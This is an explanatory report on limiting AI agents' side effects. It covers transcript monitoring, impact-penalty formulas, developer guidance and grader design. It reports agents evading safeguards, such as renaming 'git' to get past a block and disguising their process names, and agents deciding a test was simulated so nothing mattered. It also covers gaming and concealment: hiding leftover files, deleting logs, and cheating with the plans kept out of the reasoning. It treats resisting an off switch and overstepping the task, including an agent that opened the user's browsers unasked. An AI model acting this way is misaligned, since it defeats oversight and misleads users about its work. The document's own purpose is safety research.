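Tests are harder for a model to recognize when they use real material. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be artificial. The model easily identified fully simulated sessions but had more trouble with sessions that continued real coding work on a working computer. This is a reason to build tests by cutting real sessions short and continuing them, but the advantage may shrink over several steps if another model invents the tool results.

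Tests can understate the danger if an agent suspects it is being tested and is more careful than usual, or overstate it if the agent is less careful because it thinks nothing is real. In a simulated business run by the testing company Andon Labs, Fable 5 noted that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying those results to the real world.

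### Searching real transcripts

Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems because the work is genuine. Anthropic uses software to review most of its internal traffic after the fact. For Mythos 5, fewer than 0.01% of completions showed the agent getting around a restriction to reach a user's goal. In one case, a security tool blocked Git commands, so the agent stored the word "git" under another name and used that name instead. In another, a fault started several agents in the same folder. The agents shut down each other's programs to free shared resources, and some disguised the names of their own programs to protect them.

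The percentage of completions with a problem can be much lower than the percentage of runs with one, because a long run can contain hundreds of completions. If 0.01% of completions had a problem and the problems were spread evenly, about 2% of runs with 200 completions would contain at least one. The figure also counts only the problems the software recognized.

Monitoring for rare problems also takes a lot of review work. Suppose one completion in 10,000 contains a harmful side effect, and a monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless completions. In a million completions, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read, on average, more than 100 flagged completions to find each harmful one.

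Searches for past side effects can miss cases. In July 2026, Anthropic used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for security tests in which a model might have reached the internet by mistake, and reported three incidents. The search was quick but not exhaustive, and it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, the outside group investigating the incidents, and they included a fourth incident, which happened in January.

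The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, the review would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

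Finding the known cases again is only weak evidence that the search was complete. A search that catches 80% of incidents would find all four known cases about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$), assuming it is equally likely to catch each one. The filter also suits a particular kind of incident. If an agent deleted a local folder without going online, the transcript might contain no web address and would then never reach the second stage. An organization looking for deleted files or exposed keys would need to search the records again with a different filter.

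## The mathematics of penalizing impact

An impact penalty subtracts points from an agent's reward according to how much its actions change the world, so an agent that can finish a job in two ways has a reason to pick the less disruptive one. The penalty uses a comparison similar to checking a computer's files before and after a run, but applies it while the agent is still choosing what to do and damage can still be avoided.

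The idea of penalizing impact comes from reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the problem with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If the quickest route means knocking over a vase of water, the robot will probably do so. The designers could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also damage the walls, short out an electrical socket or do many other things that nobody thought to list.

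Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They also expected different jobs to have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one penalty might work for both.

### The general form

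Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave such penalties a common form. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, which depends on the current state of the world, *s*, and the agent's action, *a*. The penalty measures the agent's effects against a baseline state, *s′*. The distance *d* measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty for that distance. The agent ignores its impact if *λ* is zero and does nothing if *λ* is very high.

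A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A rule against irreversible actions would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

The result also depends on how the designers describe the world. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a spinning fan counts as constant under one description of the room and as constantly changing under another.

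### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any faster. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. An email agent with this baseline would have a reason to block incoming mail.

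The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving the dish alone. But this baseline causes a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their second test, which lasts 20 steps, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns 50 points for removing the vase. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the intact vase counts as a change at every later step. Suppose the penalty is one point a step and 18 steps remain. The agent can collect its 50 points, then avoid most of the 18-point penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

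*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it removes the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
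| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent blocks changes it didn't cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The penalty can miss delayed effects |

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact after that step, and by the time it falls, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the comparison shows no difference. To fix this, both groups of researchers use a model of the environment to project what would happen later with and without the agent's latest action, then compare the two outcomes.

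### Relative reachability

A distance measure has to give a high number for serious changes and a low one for trivial changes, without a list of which is which. Krakovna and colleagues based theirs on which states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_{\pi}(x;\,y)}\right]$$

where *π* is a plan of action, *N* is the number of steps the plan takes to get from *x* to *y*, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that discounts slow routes. The formula uses the best available plan. If *γ* is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero.

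One possible distance is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, or 1 − *R(s; s′)*. The penalty is then at its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so after breaking the first vase the agent has no reason to spare the rest.

Relative reachability instead looks at every state in the set *S* of possible states and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;\, s) - R(s_t;\, s),\; 0\big)$$

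The formula measures how much less reachable each state is from the agent's current state than from the baseline. If a state has become more reachable, the formula counts the difference as zero.

Suppose an agent has to save a new version of a report in a folder that contains the old one. The agent can write the new version at any time, but it can't recreate the old one. The folder has four possible later states. Setting *γ* to 1, so that the number of steps doesn't matter, gives these reachabilities:

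| Later state of the folder | From the baseline | After overwriting | After saving a new copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both versions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New version only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither version | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.5** | **0** |

Overwriting earns a task reward of 1. Saving a separate copy earns 0.9, because the user has to get used to a second file name. With the penalty, overwriting is worth 1 − 0.5*λ* and copying is still worth 0.9. The agent overwrites the file if

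$$1 - 0.5\lambda > 0.9, \quad \text{that is, if } \lambda < 0.2$$

At a *λ* of 0.1, overwriting the old report scores 0.95 and keeping it scores 0.9, so the agent overwrites it. At 0.3, the score for overwriting falls to 0.85, so the agent keeps the report. The calculation does not include the old report's value. The agent protects it only because losing it would make two of the four states unreachable, so it would protect a worthless draft in the same way.

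### Attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues introduced, asks how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designers choose a set of *n* auxiliary reward functions, each of which scores states according to some goal other than the task. For goal number *i*, *Vᵢ* is the most reward the agent could collect if it pursued that goal from now on. The distance is the average change across the *n* goals:

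$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|$$

This measure is closely related to relative reachability. If the set has one goal for each state of the report folder, and each goal is worth 1 when the agent reaches that state, the distance for overwriting is again 0.5. But attainable utility can also use other goals, and the vertical bars make it count gains as well as losses.

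Now suppose the agent can create an administrator key. The only auxiliary goal is to reorganize the company's database, and the key raises the value the agent could attain on that goal from 1.0 to 1.5. The key makes no state harder to reach, so relative reachability gives it no penalty. Attainable utility gives it a penalty of |1.0 − 1.5| = 0.5. At a *λ* of 0.2, this subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, so the agent benefits from creating the key only if doing so adds more than 0.1 to the task reward.

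An impact penalty can apply to gains in an agent's capability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it acts. Disabling the off switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from doing so. Amodei and colleagues raise a similar concern about a robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Even if the robot has no plan to spill the water, its designers might prefer that it not be in a position to do so.

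Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent can control its future. They rejected the simple version because it ignores the size of an effect. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, the same as a light switch, because the agent can only press it or not press it. A penalty based on attainable utility could give the button more weight if the auxiliary goals depended on the homes having power.

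A penalty that counts gains also penalizes an agent for repairing a broken backup system, because the repair increases what the agent could do later, just as obtaining the administrator key does. Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether to count gains and which measure to use are separate design choices. A version of relative reachability that counts gains would penalize obtaining the key if it made new states reachable.

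The off switch also shows why the forward projections matter. Suppose the agent has two steps to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the agent stays on. With a discount of 0.996 per step, which Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If the agent waits one step and then disables the switch, it can still get 249. Comparing only the next step therefore gives a distance of 1. A forward projection in which the agent keeps doing nothing gives a distance close to 250, because the switch turns the agent off.

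### Results on small grids

Researchers first tested these ideas on grids of a few dozen squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a test in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can take the shortest route and push the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side, where it can still be moved.

Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for the unsafe route to 1 for the best one. In the box test, agents scored 0 if they had no penalty or were penalized for the difficulty of returning to the baseline, since under that penalty moving the box in either direction incurred the maximum. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. In the sushi restaurant, however, agents using either of these measures scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1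 with the others. In the vase test, the inaction baseline led to offsetting in most versions, while the stepwise baseline never did.

These scores came from favorable settings of *λ*. For each penalty in each test, the researchers tried eight values and kept the one with the best true performance, a score the agent never saw. A designer who could measure true performance in real use would have much less need for an impact penalty.

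Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five grid tests. The table shows five of the seven agents and whether each got the best outcome.

| Agent | Box | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase on the belt | Moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
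| The same, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with the inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The comparison of the two measures isn't quite fair, because the relative reachability agent also used a different baseline and counted only losses. The last two rows suggest that these choices explain its failures, and Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices as their method.

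The auxiliary goals in these tests were random, so they contained no information about boxes or people. Five random goals were enough for good results in the box test. Turner and colleagues explain that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. Protecting the ability to pursue a few random goals therefore often protects the ability to pursue the goal the designers care about.

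### Results in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) based a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns are fragile, and the agent earns nothing for leaving them alone, but the test measures how much it disturbs them. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random.

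A small disturbance can spread across the grid, so comparing two single moments would be misleading. SafeLife averages the positions of the green cells across 1,000 states after the agent's run, and does the same for a copy of the level the agent never touched. The score is roughly how far the cells would have to move to turn one average into the other.

Agents without a penalty learned their tasks within two million steps but kept disturbing the green patterns. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents began to concentrate on their goals, and then stopped falling. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Even the best setting left safety quite poor, and larger penalties led agents to do nothing useful. In levels with spawners, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners so that no new cells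 could appear, which is another instance of the sushi problem.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. To get an auxiliary goal that an agent could learn, the researchers let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. They trained a second network for another million steps to estimate how well the agent could pursue this goal, then trained the agent on its task with the penalty.

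| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, though by very different amounts. The agents were tested on levels they had trained on. The simple starting-state penalty protected the green cells better in two of the tasks without spawners, but usually earned no reward when spawners were present. As *λ* rose, the attainable utility agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although earlier grid tests had suggested the opposite. The researchers couldn't explain why.

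Designers can also train the penalty, as Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained a separate "safety agent" on SafeLife's signal of side effects and applied it across different tasks. This avoids writing a formula for impact, but it requires a signal that already identifies side effects during training.

### Rewarding future tasks

Side effects matter partly because people will want to use the same room or computer again. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete other tasks. An agent that breaks a vase would get a smaller bonus, because it could no longer put flowers in the vase.

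A plain bonus would bring back the sushi problem, because the agent could keep more future tasks possible by taking the customer's dish. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline, such as doing nothing. The bonus is proportional to

$$\sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max\left(N_i(s_t),\; N_i(s'_t)\right)}\right]$$

where *F(i)* is the probability that the next task is *i*, and *N* is the number of steps needed to complete it, from the actual state or from the baseline. The formula uses the larger number. If the task is impossible from the baseline, that number is infinite and the task adds nothing to the bonus, so the agent gains nothing by rescuing the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a world without randomness, no other behavior earns a larger bonus than following the baseline.

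In such a world, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the report folder, saving a copy keeps all four future tasks possible and gives a bonus of 1 before weighting, while overwriting keeps two possible and gives 0.5. The difference of 0.5 equals the relative reachability penalty.

The table gives the average number of times per attempt that an agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. In the coin tests, the agent has to collect two or three coins without trapping the boxes in its way.

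| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact version worked perfectly on grids small enough for it to handle. The approximate version, which used a small neural network to estimate the values, still caused about one side effect per attempt in the largest test.

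The future-task method runs its baseline from the beginning of the task. Krakovna and colleagues defend this choice with the example of an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and its forward projection, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing would break the vase anyway, so the agent has no reason to close the door. In a baseline that runs from the start, the vase is still intact, so the agent gains by closing the door.

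### Objections and replies

A baseline should allow the agent to close the front door but prevent it from putting the vase back on the belt. Closing the door undoes a step that the agent only needed along the way, while putting the vase back undoes the purpose of the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that existing baselines either allow both kinds of undoing or prevent both.

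According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna's group proposed letting the agent undo its effects but continuing to reward it for as long as the task stays done, so that undoing the task would lose more reward than it avoided in penalties. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to do this might also outweigh the penalty for other side effects. It would also give the agent a reason to resist being shut down, and some tasks have no clear finished state. They suggest mapping which events cause which, then discouraging the agent from undoing anything that follows from completing the task. This would require a reliable causal map of the environment, and they leave open how to apply it to tasks without a distinct goal.

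Doing nothing may also be dangerous, since a driving agent that stops acting on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna's 2018 paper uses an earlier version of this example to show how a bad baseline can hide other harms. If the agent's behavior is always compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty. An engineer could define a safer default, such as staying in the lane, but would need a new one for each kind of work.

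Another objection is that a larger impact isn't always more harmful. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing *λ* doesn't help, because a high value makes the agent shut the plant down and a low one doesn't change which reaction it chooses. Designers who use attainable utility can partly address this by choosing auxiliary goals that depend on clean water. But then they have to specify what they value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

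Chaotic environments make it hard to find a good *λ*. If every action leads to a very different future, every action has a large distance. Suppose that in the report example, the distance is 0.85 for overwriting and 0.75 for saving a copy. The agent now prefers copying to overwriting only if *λ* is above 1, and to doing nothing only if *λ* is below 1.2. A designer who follows the usual advice, which is to start with a high *λ* and lower it until the agent becomes useful, could miss this range. Lowering *λ* from 1.3 to 0.9 would take the agent from doing nothing to overwriting the file.

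One reply is to describe the world more coarsely, so that the weather or the exact position of every object doesn't count. Lindner and colleagues answer that small causes can still have effects large enough to show up in a coarse description, and that a capable agent may need the details to predict what its actions will do. They see more promise in comparing probabilities instead of single futures. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the agent acts, it doesn't add to the measured impact. SafeLife's scoring similarly averages over 1,000 states.

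They also suggest that the agent ask a person for guidance when the distance is large. A much cruder measure would work for this, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary question instead of a failed task.

### Why the formulas don't fit language-model agents

Relative reachability needs a list of states. That is manageable on a grid, but an ordinary computer, where an agent works with files, email and websites, has far too many states to list. A folder of 30 files that can each be present or absent has more than a billion, even ignoring what the files contain. Krakovna's 2018 method also compares every state with every other, which for 30 files means about a billion billion pairs. That paper suggests a shorter list of representative states, which would be practical. It might cover whether each old file is recoverable and whether the user's other programs still start. But someone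 has to write that list, and it may well leave out the side effects the agent actually causes.

Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a list of goals, but it needs an estimate of how well the agent could pursue each goal after each possible action. Learning one such estimate took a million steps in SafeLife, which is more practice than an agent can get on a company's live mailbox.

Many effects also happen where the agent can't see them. After sending an email to the wrong person, it may see only a notice that the message went out. Turner and colleagues list distant effects and environments that the agent can only partly observe as open problems for their method. Disclosures are even harder to penalize, because both measures track what the agent can do rather than what happens to other people. If an agent publishes a customer list, it can still reach nearly every state and pursue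 nearly every goal it could before, so the penalty is close to zero. Designers could add the customers' privacy as an auxiliary goal, but they would again be listing harms one at a time.

"Doing nothing" is often hard to define for such an agent. A tester can run a copy of a sandbox without the agent, but a live system has no copy to run. If an agent stops halfway through moving a database, the company's website may stay offline. And if the agent hadn't answered a complaint, an employee might have, perhaps with a larger refund. Working out that baseline would require modeling the company's staff as well as its computers.

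Even a correct formula might not produce the intended behavior, because the mathematics describes an agent that plans optimally for its reward. A later note on Turner's web page about the SafeLife paper *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. In that view, rewards only shape a model during training, and the trained model may not act as if it were still calculating them.

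Experiments with language models show another limit of raising *λ*. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in environments that had loopholes and listed penalties, such as 100 points for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from zero to 20. Heavier penalties narrowed or slowed the models' search for loopholes but didn't fundamentally change what the training rewarded. The penalties covered specific events rather than impact in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about impact penalties.

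### A version for language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility to language-model agents. Their method works while the agent is running and doesn't retrain it. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score, *U*. Other models, called overseers, score the same actions for qualities such as honesty or safety. One action serves as the cautious default, *a₀*, which replaces doing nothing. The harness then picks the action with the highest value of

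$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where *qᵢ* is the score from overseer *i*. The sum has the same form as attainable utility, but the overseers' opinions replace the estimates of how well the agent could pursue other goals. This removes the need for a list of states or a million practice steps.

The method also adjusts *λ* automatically. After each action, someone or something reports a loss *ℓ* between 0, for no harm, and 1. The harness then updates *λ*:

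$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here *α* is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If *α* is 10% and *η* is 0.1, each fully harmful action raises *λ* by 0.09 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions cancel out one harmful one, so *λ* settles where about one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run average loss can't exceed *α* if the default action is always harmless and the overseers always score it differently from the alternatives.

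They tested the method on text adventure games, in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The table shows averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
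| Always the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, and at the loosest target the agent earned about as much as it did with no penalty. In a separate coding test, weaker models also limited how often harmful changes from a stronger agent got through.

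Neither experiment measured ordinary side effects such as stray files or copied data. The method would catch those only if an overseer noticed them, because it does not penalize an action that looks the same as the default to every overseer. It also depends on reports of each loss, and the owner of a leaked key may not find out for months. Overman and Bayati allow for delayed reports in their proof, but only up to a fixed limit. They add that the method is less suitable for very rare disasters, since it controls an average. An agent could delete a company's only backup and still meet a 5% target, and *λ* would rise only after the backup was gone.

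## Training and instructing agents to limit side effects

Developers can also reduce side effects without calculating an impact penalty at every step. They can give a model written instructions about what to avoid, and they can reward careful work during training so that the model works carefully by default. Neither method must make the agent so cautious that it fails to finish its task.

### What developers tell their models

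The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told agents to work within a "scope of autonomy", an understanding with the user about which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. An agent booking a business trip to London, for example, would confirm the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget before spending anything. Agents needed approval for any step outside the scope, even one that seemed to be in the user's interest. If they handed work to other agents, they had to hold them to the same limits.

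Within the scope, the agent had to avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting harm that the user might not have intended. Before an irreversible step, it could make a backup, try a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing) or record how to reverse it. In one example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred answer offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

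In October 2026, OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody could override, to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, because users could already agree to a wider scope. There is a small difference on paper, since the old version required an agent to minimize side effects even within a wide scope, and a user can now waive that requirement.

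Under a related root-level rule, the agent should treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The 2025 version contained a similar rule. In the security tests described earlier, agents did the opposite when they decided that real people were simulated. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects. A narrow reading of "side effects" would leave out breaking into a system, which was often the agent's main action in those tests.

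The revised document also has a section on using context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarizes. A model shouldn't save a one-time request as a lasting preference, or claim to have deleted something without knowing that it has. An agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the payee's bank details have changed. These rules address failures like the note about skipping slow tests and Ash's report that a secret was gone. But they describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

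Anthropic guides Claude with a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid waiting idly for a person on long tasks, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work. Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

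A model's agreement with such a document is poor evidence that the model will follow it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Mythos 5.2 about the constitution, it endorsed the document overall but added in every response that they shouldn't trust the endorsement, because it had been trained on the text. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes this result from the model's system card.

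### Turning guidance into rewards

In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader, which is a program or another model that scores each attempt at a task. If the grader checks only whether a bug is gone, an agent that fixes the bug and deletes the user's notes gets the full reward.

Designers can change training tasks to require agents to preserve existing work. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to the model's November 2025 system card. During the agent's coding training, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits to the same files. The agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. This may help explain why it beat GPT-5-Codex on preserving users' changes, though the two models also differed in other ways.

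Designers can also have the grader inspect the machine's final state as well as the answer. The grader could use the before-and-after comparison from testing and deduct points for each unexplained change. It would still need to read the agent's final message, since an agent can make no unwanted changes and still misreport what it did.

**Smaller edits.** A grader could subtract points for each extra line of code, but this would discourage useful work such as writing tests. A more precise grader would penalize only code that the task's tests show to be unnecessary, but Goel and colleagues found that this standard often flags needed code too.

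**Credit for stopping.** Chen and colleagues' agents behaved better once they had an accepted way to hand over a problem. Training could build on this by mixing ordinary tasks with tasks that no agent can finish without help, and giving an agent full marks on those if it accurately describes the obstacle.

The credit for stopping has to depend on whether the task has a real obstacle. Suppose solving a task earns 1 point, failing earns nothing and stopping always earns 0.5. An agent with a 40% chance of success would average 0.4 points by trying, so it would score higher by giving up, even on a task that is merely hard. Designers can avoid this by giving the credit only on tasks with an obstacle, which they can identify because they planted the obstacles.

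### How a penalty can teach an agent to hide things

Suppose an agent in training has to summarize a sales file and creates four extra files: a copy of the data, a script and two logs. The grader gives 1 point for a correct summary and subtracts 0.1 for each extra file left in the project folder. It also subtracts 0.01 for each extra step, to discourage wasted time. Cleaning up properly takes five steps because the agent has to check which files it created, while moving all four to a folder the grader doesn't search takes only one step.

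| What the agent does | Penalty for leftovers | Cost of extra steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the files | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Checks and deletes them | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Moves them out of sight | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The agent that hides the files scores highest, and the second copy of the customer data is now harder to find than if the agent had done nothing. If an agent happens to write its scratch files outside the project folder in some attempts, those attempts score higher and training makes the habit more common, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone.

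If the grader finds leftovers by reading a log, an agent can also raise its score by deleting the log. Unless the grader checks that the user's files are still there, an agent that runs a quick command to delete every recent file would also score 0.99, even if one of those files was the user's draft.

Training has produced this kind of concealment in a related setting. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a coding model at OpenAI when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down its plans. Cheating is different from leaving files behind, but in both cases the grader can penalize only what it sees.

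The best defense is to let the grader see more. The harness can record the whole machine before and after each attempt and keep the recordings and logs where the agent can't change them. If that is too slow for every attempt, the designers can search a random sample. Let *p* be the chance that a search takes place and finds the hidden files, and *F* an extra penalty for hiding them. The average score for hiding the files is then

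$$0.99 - p\,(0.40 + F)$$

Cleaning up scores 0.95, so it is the better choice if *p*(0.40 + *F*) is greater than 0.04, where *p* is the chance that the search finds the leftovers and *F* is the extra penalty. Without an extra penalty, *p* has to exceed 10%. If *F* is 1 point, 3% is enough. But if the search doesn't cover rented servers or the agent's memory notes, *p* is zero for leftovers there, however large the penalty.

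A grader can also discourage an agent from reporting its side effects. Suppose the grader subtracts 0.1 points for a rented server left running, but detects such servers only half the time. An agent that lacks permission to shut the server down loses 0.05 points on average if it says nothing and 0.1 if it reports the server. The grader should therefore subtract less than 0.05 for a server that the agent reports.

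The reward should still subtract something for each reported file. Otherwise, the agent will list its four files instead of deleting them, because deleting them loses 0.05 points. Deleting them scores better only if the penalty for each reported file is more than 0.0125 points. A better rule may be to subtract nothing for a reported leftover that the agent really couldn't remove, and the full penalty for one that it could have.

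### The cost of asking

An agent that asks before every action has few side effects but saves its user little work. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The two aims conflict whenever a missing detail determines what the agent will change.

A simple rule is to ask when

$$qH > c$$

where *q* is the chance that the agent has guessed wrong, *H* is the time needed to repair the mistake and *c* is the time the question takes. Suppose a question costs the user two minutes. If a wrongly deleted email takes an hour to replace, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 3%. If it archives the email and the user can restore it in four minutes, it needs to ask only when that chance is above 50%. A reversible method therefore saves questions as well as emails.

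The rule works only if the agent estimates *q* realistically. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that this would affect only a practice system. Each extra question also makes the others less useful. The 2025 Model Spec warned that asking about trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically, a habit that contributed to many of the accidents described earlier.

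According to Breunig, users complain when models check in too often, so developers have built models that make assumptions and carry on. The agent seems capable to users who agree with its assumptions, but those who disagree may struggle to find the assumptions because the agent produces more work than anyone can review.

### An ordinary bug fix

*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that took a great deal of initiative on a small job. Willison had noticed an unwanted scrollbar in a text box of Datasette Agent, a program he was working on. Before leaving the room, he gave Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5, a screenshot and asked it to look for the cause in the program's dependencies (the other software it relies on).

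When he came back, the agent was opening windows in his own web browsers. He hadn't told it to use a browser and hadn't thought that it could operate one. He later worked out what it had done:

- It wrote test pages in a temporary folder and opened them in Safari.
- It searched the list of windows open on his machine for the right one, then took a picture of it.
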